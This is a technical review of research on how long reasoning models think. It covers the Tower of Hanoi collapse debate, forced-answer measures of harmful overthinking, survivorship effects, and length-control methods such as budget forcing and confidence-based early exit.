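Ordinary benchmarks mix many kinds of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), instead used four puzzles that can be enlarged one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

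Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better with fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero on large ones with or without it. Reasoning traces grew longer with puzzle size at first, then shortened as accuracy approached zero, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. On the small puzzles, thinking models often found a correct solution early and went on to try incorrect ones.

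The collapse received most of the attention and most of the objections. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that solutions to the larger Hanoi puzzles barely fit within the output limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks. Some models also wrote that they were cutting their list of moves short. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, the solver must ferry pairs of people across under certain rules. With a three-seat boat, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the researchers still marked models as failing on those sizes. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

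In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing from six pairs up. They kept their main conclusion because the failures began at much smaller sizes. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. The models failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The output limit can't explain these errors, because it would lead to a shortened list of moves, not an illegal move. Lawsen's program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the recursive method is in many textbooks and writing it down doesn't require the model to track the disks over hundreds of moves. But anyone can make a mistake in 255 moves, and the researchers counted a solution with one wrong move as a failure.

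*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) found some support for each side. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to fail at around eight disks in Hanoi even when asked for only a few moves at a time, which kept each output short. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

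Later studies have adjusted the test to meet the objections. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) stopped at eight disks to avoid the token limit, and *LEAD* (2026) gave the model the best strategy in the prompt, so researchers could tell a badly chosen move from a badly executed one. The collapse near eight disks occurred in models from the first half of 2025, and is little evidence of whether models from late 2026 would also fail there.

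### Why length is a poor measure of difficulty

The Hanoi puzzle shows that a very long solution isn't necessarily hard to find. Each move follows from a simple rule, so Lawsen argues that the number of moves mostly measures how much execution a puzzle requires. The models' results fit this, since they could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves and still fail a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11.

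On average, the length of a reasoning trace gives some indication of a question's difficulty. Pu and colleagues found that models wrote more on questions they tended to get wrong. But the length of a single trace is much less informative, because the same model can write very different amounts on the same question. QwQ-32B's longest and shortest responses to a question differed by 13,662 tokens on average. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) estimates that many questions with long traces need little or no written reasoning, and several models broadly agree on these estimates.

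Two traces of equal length can also differ greatly in content, which a token count does not measure. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared two training methods that produced responses of almost identical length. One of the models abandoned lines of reasoning 41% less often than the other, hedged 14% less, and was 1.3 points more accurate.

A long trace can also be a sign of underthinking, in which a model starts many approaches without thinking any of them through. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that incorrect responses on hard benchmarks used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. Hard questions probably cause some of both the switching and the errors, so the correlation doesn't prove that switching makes answers wrong. Still, a controller that cuts every long trace short could make underthinking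 worse.

### Why models write so much on easy problems

A training reward that ignores length gives a model no reason to stop early, but that alone doesn't explain why some easy questions produce much longer traces than others. Aggarwal and colleagues found that superficial features of a question affect trace length. Questions with numeric answers produced long traces even when they asked for simple facts, and each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the trace by about 42 tokens. The researchers suggest that models learned to treat numbers as a sign of difficulty because their training emphasised maths heavily.

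The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In one trace that Shojaee and colleagues published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a two-disk Hanoi puzzle in three moves and then repeated the solution at least six times. Several of the repetitions came after the model doubted the prompt's description of the goal and suspected a typo, so some of the "overthinking" was a response to an unclear question.

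Other explanations concern how the model stops reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes overthinking to failures of control and termination. Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures by having Gemini 2.5 Pro divide traces into sub-thoughts, each with its own answer. Qwen3-235B tended to explore too much, moving between several answers and sometimes abandoning a correct one. Most of the other models, including Qwen3-32B, tended to verify too much, settling on an answer late and then repeatedly rechecking it.

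Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as any reasoning after the point where another sub-thought adds less accuracy than a chosen threshold. On one level of date arithmetic, a ninth sub-thought raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 84.76% to 85.06%. With a threshold of one percentage point, all reasoning after the eighth sub-thought counts as overthinking.

Finding that point requires knowing the correct answers, so they also tried a rule that works without them, stopping the model after two consecutive checks of the same answer. This roughly halved the length of both models' traces. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 62.2%, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Allowing a third check raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 80.2%, so much of its apparently redundant checking was useful.

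## Testing whether further reasoning helps or harms an answer

An extra check is useful only if the model would have given a worse answer without it. Researchers can test this by interrupting the reasoning and asking for an answer. Three studies from 2026 did this, and their estimates of how often further reasoning leads a model away from a correct answer range from about 3% of traces to a third of the problems in a test.

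### The forced-answer test

The test begins with a complete reasoning trace, which the researchers leave unchanged. They then:

1. choose a series of points along the trace, such as every 512 tokens;
2. cut the trace at one of these points and discard the rest;
3. add a short text that closes the thinking and leads into a final answer;
4. let the model complete the answer, and compare it with the answer key;
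5. repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other point.

A forced answer is what the model writes after each cut. Suppose five cuts give the answers wrong, right, right, right, right. The model could have stopped at the second cut, so the reasoning after that is verbose overthinking. If the answers are wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, the model has lost a correct answer, so the extra reasoning is harmful overthinking. A trace that goes wrong, right, wrong, right, right still counts as verbose because it ends correctly.

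The text added to force an answer has to be insistent. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, it begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) closed the thinking block of 160 traces cut short, without such a cue. In 69% of cases, the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens. In the rest, the forced and unforced answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. A forced answer is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to what a model would answer if it stopped by itself.

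Researchers can measure redundant reasoning without an answer key by forcing the model to answer at different points in its reasoning and finding the earliest answer that matches its final one. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, depending on the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a stricter criterion, counting only the text after the correct answer appears in the response. The median share of such text was 92% on CogniLoad, a synthetic reasoning benchmark, but zero on GSM8K and two sets of logic problems. The measured redundancy therefore depends heavily on the task, and on whether the model must have written the answer or only be able to give it when forced.

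### Stopping at the first correct answer

*Thinking Past the Answer* forced models to give one answer before any reasoning and one at every line break. It then compared each model's usual accuracy with oracle stopping, which ends a trace at its first correct forced answer. Oracle stopping requires knowing the correct answer, so it cannot be used in practice and serves only as a ceiling for comparison.

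Most of the experiments used models that reason about images and text. Across five such models and six benchmarks, oracle stopping raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, more than the models had gained from reasoning training. Language-only models gained even more in a smaller test.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, MathVista (images) | 70.5% | 73.0% | 84.9% |
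| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

Oracle stopping, which ends a trace at its first correct answer, raises accuracy by exactly the rate of harmful overthinking, because it corrects every trace that was right at some point but ended wrong and changes no other result. For Qwen3 on GPQA, 22.1% of traces were right at some point but ended wrong, so oracle stopping raises accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9%. It is unclear how many traces the AIME scores are based on, because a single pass over the 30 problems would give only multiples of 3.3 points, and some of the scores are not.

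When the researchers stopped the image-and-text models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9. But harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

A separate model classified the mistakes in 4,842 harmful traces. Misread images and faulty logic were more frequent than arithmetic errors, which were not the most common kind for any pairing of model and benchmark. In one trace, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, even though its own explanation was that herring would increase.

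### The accuracy peak and the oracle frontiers

A single forced answer may be right by chance. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, the researchers therefore forced 16 answers at each cut and recorded the share that were correct. They used six open models and 963 questions, with 16 traces per question and a cut about every 256 tokens. The peak of a trace is the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. It gives two measures:

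overthinking ratio = thinking tokens after the peak / all thinking tokens

accuracy degradation = accuracy at the peak − accuracy at the end

Suppose a trace has 2,000 tokens, and 12 of 16 answers are correct after 800 tokens but only 10 of 16 are correct at the end. Its overthinking ratio is (2,000 − 800) / 2,000 = 60%, and its accuracy degradation is 75% − 62.5% = 12.5 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tokens after the peak | Fall in accuracy from the peak |
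|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

Accuracy falls most on GPQA Diamond, although its redundancy is below average, so the amount of redundant reasoning is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. The best stopping point also varied between traces of the same question. Two such traces from the same model differed on average by 20 points in overthinking ratio and 10 points in accuracy degradation.

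The same data form OTBench, a benchmark that compares stopping methods with the best result their kind of decision allows. For each strategy, the researchers calculated the highest average accuracy reachable with an average of at most B thinking tokens per trace. Plotting that accuracy for every value of B gives the strategy's oracle frontier. The strategies are:

- Routing chooses between no thinking and full thinking for each question.
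- A fixed budget sets one token limit per question, which all 16 traces share.
- Early exit chooses a separate stopping point for each trace.

| Strategy | Highest accuracy | Share of the full token budget needed to match full thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | about 73% | 71.4% |
| Fixed budget | about 76% | 35.0% |
| Early exit | about 81% | 14.2% |

Full thinking scored 72.3%. The ranking of the strategies follows from their definitions, because setting a fixed budget to zero or a very large number reproduces routing, and early exit can reproduce any fixed budget. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, since perfect routing would barely improve accuracy, whereas perfect early exit would match full thinking with a seventh of the tokens. The OTBench researchers also adapted one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of their frontiers.

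The early-exit ceiling is the accuracy from stopping every trace at its peak, which equals the accuracy of full thinking plus the 9.03-point fall. If luck inflates the peaks, it inflates the ceiling by the same amount, so the ceiling is not separate evidence of harm.

### The answer available now and the answer at the end

Whether to stop reasoning depends on two probabilities at the same point in a trace. Zhou and colleagues call the probability that the current answer is correct "commitment" and the probability that the model's eventual answer will be correct "verdict".

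expected gain from stopping now = commitment − verdict

Suppose two reasoning traces each have a 60% chance of reaching a correct answer if they continue. The first trace's current answer has an 80% chance of being correct, so stopping now gains 20 percentage points. The second's has a 30% chance, so stopping now loses 30 points. A predictor of final correctness would give 60% for both, so its output could not be used to distinguish them.

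Watching the prediction over time doesn't solve this. A perfect forecast already allows for everything the forecaster can expect to happen, so its expected change is always zero. (Someone who gives a 60% chance of rain and expects to lower it to 50% in an hour should give 50% now.) Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The commitment has no such constraint, and the gap between the two probabilities reflects the changes still to come:

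commitment − verdict = −(sum of the expected future changes in the commitment)

If the commitment to the current answer is 80% and each of the four remaining steps will lower it by 5 points on average, the verdict is already 60%. The verdict can stay at 60% while the reasoning lowers the commitment.

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues ran a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH-500 and forced an answer every 512 tokens. They took every trace that had a correct forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens, whether its final answer was right or wrong, which gave 379 starting points. The model wrote four new continuations from each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens on the whole trace. Since all 379 forced answers were correct, errors in the continuations measure how often further reasoning loses a correct answer.

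Continuing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the places tested, and at least two of the four lost it at 13. In a larger run with eight traces for each of 367 problems, 3.4% of traces reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one, and ten problems produced 40% of these cases. Harmful overthinking is therefore rare in this model, but it recurs on a few problems.

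Another experiment shows how much the two probabilities can differ. At 90 of the correct points, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a specific wrong answer as the right one. The model was correct only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the time when it kept reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A controller that stopped right after the insertion would often have returned a wrong answer that the model nearly always corrects with further reasoning.

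### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Forced answers | Where the loss starts | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking Past the Answer* | One at every line break | The first correct answer | 20 to 33 points on GPQA and AIME |
| *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* | 16 about every 256 tokens | The peak of each trace | 9.0 points across four benchmarks |
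| Zhou and colleagues | One every 512 tokens | Early correct answers, followed by fresh continuations | 3.6 points on MATH-500 |

Using the answer key to pick the first correct answer counts lucky guesses as successes. If a model guessed at random on a four-option question, independently at each of ten cuts, the chance of at least one right guess would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, while the final guess would be right only 25% of the time. The test would count the 69-point gap as harmful overthinking, even though the model was only guessing. Real forced answers at neighbouring cuts resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller. But Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps, which gives many chances for a lucky guess.

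Forcing 16 answers at each cut reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is exactly 50% at all of 20 cuts. The best-scoring cut will typically have about 12 correct answers out of 16, so accuracy will appear to fall by about 25 points from that cut even though the chance of a correct answer is constant.

Perfectly measured probabilities would still leave a subtler bias, because a trace's best moment will usually look better than its end, even if nobody could have known at the time that it was the best. Similarly, a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses can always look back to a moment when the winnings were at least as high as at the end, but that doesn't mean continuing was a bad bet.

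Fresh continuations avoid this bias. The difference is clearest at 12 of Zhou and colleagues' starting points, where the original traces all went on to lose the correct answer. Fresh continuations from the same points kept it 47.9% of the time. A lucky forced answer can still get a trace into the sample, but this would make the 3.6-point estimate too high, if anything.

*Thinking Past the Answer* responds to the objection that harmful overthinking reflects lucky guesses by comparing question formats. If luck were responsible, harmful overthinking should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy, but the rate was 11% on those and 24% on free-form questions. This is evidence against blind guessing, especially on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But the two formats contain different questions. If the free-form problems are harder or produce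 longer traces, there would be more wrong final answers and more chances for a correct answer to appear along the way. A model considering three candidate answers can also state the right one without having settled on it.

The researchers also varied the random seed, the wording of the forcing text and the model that reads off the answers. The estimated stopping points stayed in much the same order across questions. This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but luck could still affect it, because a question that is easy to guess correctly will be easy to guess every time.

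In the most useful check, the OTBench researchers recalculated the fall from the peak with fewer forced answers per cut. With 4, 8, 12 and 16 answers, the fall was 11.07, 9.87, 9.34 and 9.03 points. Luck clearly accounts for part of it, since a real fall would not depend on the number of answers. The four figures lie almost exactly on the curve 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers. If that pattern continued, the fall would approach about 7 points as n grew, and this would still include the effect of choosing the peak in hindsight. A stronger test would pick the peak with half of the answers and measure its accuracy with the other half, but the researchers did not report one.

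The number of harmful cases found also depends on the spacing of the cuts. On a matched set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues cut every 1,024 or 512 tokens and found five harmful cases at either spacing. Cutting every 256 tokens, they found seven. The two additional traces had briefly reached a correct answer that the wider spacing missed. Cutting at every line break would presumably find more.

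Much of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. On MATH-500, which two of the studies used, OTBench's fall from the peak is only 1.83 points, so the results there differ little on harm. OTBench's large falls are on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, but Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics. They found no harmful cases in 120 traces on AIME 2024, but only 12 of those traces ever had an early correct answer that further reasoning could lose. It is therefore unclear how much of the 17-point fall on GPQA is real, and fresh continuations on those questions would be a good way to find out.

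### Why accuracy falls among the longest traces

Evidence of harm often takes the form of a curve in which accuracy falls as the number of thinking tokens grows. Such a curve can fall even if no answer gets worse. Easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the traces still running at a high token count are mostly attempts at hard problems. This is a survivorship effect, because each point on the curve averages over a different set of traces. Zhou and colleagues split the change between two token counts into two parts:

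total change = change within the traces that remain + change in which traces remain

Here are four invented traces, with ten forced answers from each trace at each point.

| Trace | Correct after 1,000 tokens | Correct after 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | Already finished |
| B | 9 of 10 | Already finished |
| C | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| D | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

After 1,000 tokens, all four traces are still running and average accuracy is (90 + 90 + 30 + 10) / 4 = 55%. After 2,000 tokens, only C and D are still running and the average is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30%. This 25-point drop looks like serious overthinking.

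But extra reasoning improved C and D, the only traces that received it, by 10 points each, so the change within the remaining traces is +10. The change due to which traces remain is calculated only from accuracies after 1,000 tokens, when C and D averaged 20% and all four traces averaged 55%, which gives 20 − 55 = −35. The two parts add up to the total change, 10 − 35 = −25.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real traces. The figures below are changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384.

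| Model and test | Total change | Within the remaining traces | Which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B, MATH-500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
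| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500, long traces | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The within-trace change was positive in all 11 settings tested, but for the long traces its 95% interval runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so a small loss is possible. Even when the average change is positive, further reasoning can still harm individual traces, as the 379 starting points showed.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports overthinking at 2,000 tokens on easy problems and at 8,000 on hard ones. It also tracks changes of answer on individual problems, which is better evidence than a fall in average accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that the probability of remaining correct drops to about 0.2 some 100 steps after the first correct answer. However, its image-and-text traces average only 17 steps, so those that continue for another 100 are very unusual, and the model may well have been confused from the start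 in those cases.

### How much perfect stopping could gain

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how well early stopping could do at best on MATH-500, using traces they had set aside for this purpose. Their oracle stops each trace at its first correct forced answer, or lets it run to the end if there is none. They also replayed published stopping rules on the saved traces, adding 48 tokens to the total for each forced answer a rule needs.

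| Rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Oracle stopping | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Zhou and colleagues' own alarm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Vote over all forced answers | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Stop when two answers in a row agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

The oracle gained 1.8 points with the smaller model and 2.5 with the larger one, while saving 39% of the tokens. Each gain corresponds to only two rescued traces, out of 110 for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. The 95% intervals run from 0 to 4.5 points for the smaller model and from 0 to 6.2 for the larger.

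Like the oracle in *Thinking Past the Answer*, this one uses the answer key to pick correct answers, so it also counts answers that are correct by luck. It has fewer chances to do so because each trace is cut at most eight times. Cutting at every line break would raise the oracle's accuracy, but a rule that works without the key might not achieve the same gain.

None of the rule settings that the researchers could replay, 44 on the smaller model and 21 on the larger one, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the smaller model, the settings that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. The researchers' own alarm, meant to predict when an answer is eroding, did no better than cutting every trace at a fixed length that used the same number of tokens on average.

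The replay's results are weaker evidence against the published rules than they appear. Several of the rules check the answer after every reasoning step, but the saved forced answers were about ten times further apart than that. Two rules never triggered at their published settings. The replay also left out rules that rely on the model's confidence, because the researchers had not saved the token probabilities. Still, it suggests that on problems like these, a good stopping rule should be judged mainly by the tokens it saves.

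### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Mathematics benchmarks may be the wrong place to look for harm from longer reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to provoke this harm in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. "Inverse scaling" means that performance gets worse as some resource grows, in this case the number of thinking tokens.

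Their simplest task states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, nearly all answers were correct. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. The reasoning traces show models getting distracted by the numbers, considering the simple answer, and then returning to the numbers. When the irrelevant material was Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, but that of OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

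A variant made trivial questions resemble famous puzzles. One question mentions the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy on these questions, apparently because it made the paradox harder to recognise.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Including examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

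Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a given amount of reasoning, from none to many thousands of tokens. They included every question at every budget, so survivorship (a changing mix of questions) cannot explain a fall in accuracy. In the natural version, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. This also keeps the questions the same, but the model determines how long each response is. If confusion makes a model both write more and answer wrongly, the longest responses will be the least accurate even if the extra reasoning does no harm.

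With five distracting sentences and no set reasoning budget, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but no such fall appeared when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit question fell in both conditions, which is much better evidence that the extra reasoning itself was harmful. On logic-grid puzzles, too, the falls were stronger and more consistent without a set budget. With one, Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse, and then recovered.

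These experiments show that longer reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks designed to elicit those errors. They found no comparable drop in accuracy on GSM8K and three other arithmetic datasets. A method for controlling reasoning length could therefore look harmless on the usual arithmetic tests and still make a model worse at questions that contain irrelevant information.

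## Limiting, extending and stopping the written reasoning

Anyone who can read and edit a model's text can control its reasoning without changing its weights or activations. The simplest way is to ask the model to reason less.

### Asking for brevity

Chain of Draft, a prompt from 2025, tells the model to keep each reasoning step to five words or fewer. The word limit is the only setting, and the method adds only a line to the prompt at run time. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaOne*, tried it with three models on six benchmarks and found that average accuracy rose by about 2 to 3 points. However, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, found that it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on MATH-500 by 35% but lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 62.6%.

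The limit on total output probably explains much of the disagreement. The *AlphaOne* tests stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, whereas Xia and colleagues allowed 32,768. Under the higher limit, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 16,776 tokens on AIME 2024, about twice the *AlphaOne* limit. Under the lower limit, many traces must have ended without an answer, so almost anything that shortens them can raise accuracy. The other result is also odd, because missing reasoning should hurt hard problems most, yet the same prompt barely changed Qwen3-8B's AIME score (76.0% without it, 76.7% with it). Some of the loss on MATH-500 may come from answers that the grader could not read.

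Models are poor at following token limits stated in the prompt. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to follow such limits stayed within them in only 40% of test runs. Stating the limit as a number of steps, each of about 100 tokens, raised this to 60%, but the model wrote longer steps when given fewer of them. Resampling until a trace is short enough guarantees the limit, but with a limit of 3,500 tokens this took an average of 655 attempts per problem.

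### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues' own method, budget forcing, leaves the counting to a program:

- To set a maximum, the program waits until the trace reaches the limit, then adds the marker that closes the thinking block and, optionally, the words "Final Answer:".
- To set a minimum, it blocks the closing marker whenever the model tries to write it, and adds "Wait" so that the reasoning goes on.

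The user chooses a token limit or a number of "Waits", and the only extra computation at run time is generating the added text. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and began to end its reasoning. After the program added "Wait", the model recounted and found three.

The researchers tested the method on s1-32B, an ordinary Qwen model they had trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Budget forcing raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The choice of word made little difference. When the program blocked the closing marker twice, the model scored 53.3% with "Wait" and 50.0% with either "Hmm" or "Alternatively", a difference of one problem. Accuracy levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

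Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in these tests comes from imposing a maximum length. If a lower limit cuts off the reasoning on more problems, accuracy will rise with the limit for any model, including one with no reasoning training. That curve does not show whether controlling the length of a model's reasoning can make it more accurate than it is without intervention.

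Adding "Wait" is the part that could improve on normal performance, but Wu found that it rarely did. s1-32B's accuracy began to fluctuate after the fourth "Wait" because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. A distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% on AIME with zero, one or two additions of "Wait", and kept its previous answer about 98% of the time. However, Wu added the word after a complete response and sent the whole conversation back to the model, which differs somewhat from keeping a thinking block open.

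In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) blocked the marker that ends the reasoning in three distilled models. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Each average covers the whole test set, so a changing mix of problems cannot explain the fall. But a model that has finished rarely continues for another 15,000 tokens unless forced to, so the result is better evidence against repeatedly adding "Wait" than against long reasoning in general. Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy from a 16,000-token budget by splitting it among several independent traces and taking a majority vote.

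### Skipping the thinking block

A program can also write the whole thinking block itself. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and closed it. The model then went straight to a written solution. A milder version forces only the first words of the trace. The only thing to tune is which problems to use the method on, and it adds almost no computation.

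Ma and colleagues used a distilled model with 32 billion parameters. With no limit on length, the model used between a fifth and a half as many tokens when it skipped the reasoning block, but it was less accurate on a single attempt at most tasks. On formal theorem proving, however, it was about as accurate with or without the block, and skipping it took 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens.

They then gave both modes the same token budget, using budget forcing to end any response that reached it. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, skipping the thinking block scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9%. That budget is enough for a complete short solution but cuts off a long trace near its beginning, which helps explain the gap. Thinking was ahead again at around 3,500 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, thinking won even with small budgets, probably because the model wrote nearly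 as much without the block.

Skipping does better when the model can make several attempts. Ma and colleagues also measured the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of attempts sampled for a problem, c is the number that were correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of four attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 2/4 = 50% and pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 83%. At equal token use, skipping scored higher from k = 2 onwards, even with the larger budgets. That advantage is most useful where a program can check which attempt is right, as with formal proofs.

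On hard problems with a single attempt, the method usually fails because the model commits to an answer too soon. In Xia and colleagues' tests, skipping lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 97.2% to 86.0% on MATH-500 and from 76.0% to 30.0% on AIME.

### Dynamic early exit

A fixed limit treats every trace alike. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, instead let the model's confidence decide when to stop. Their method, DEER, works as follows:

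1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought.
2. The program replaces "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The program calculates the model's confidence in that answer.
4. If the confidence is above a threshold, the program closes the thinking block. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer, restores "Wait" and lets the reasoning continue.

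The confidence is the average, over the tokens of the trial answer, of the highest probability the model gives to any token at that position:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If a trial answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.97, the confidence is 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, the model would continue reasoning. On MATH-500, the model stopped too early with a threshold of 0.9 and too late with 1.0, while thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results.

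Across four distilled models and four benchmarks, DEER shortened responses by 30% to 43%, measured in words, and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The conference version, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reports reductions in length of 19.1% to 80.1%, with accuracy gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points. Probing less often can improve accuracy. When a 14-billion-parameter model gave trial answers at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", each trace had about 10 stretches of reasoning instead of 34. Accuracy was 3.3 points higher, but the reduction in length fell from 43% to 31%.

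Averaging over tokens suits short answers better than code. Suppose a trial program has 95 routine tokens with a probability of 1 and five tokens with a probability of 0.5 that determine whether it works. The confidence is (95 + 2.5) / 100 = 0.975, high enough to stop even though all five of the tokens that matter are uncertain. Yang and colleagues noticed this dilution and raised the threshold to 0.97 for code. At that setting, DEER still shortened responses by 63% and raised accuracy by 4.3 points on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks.

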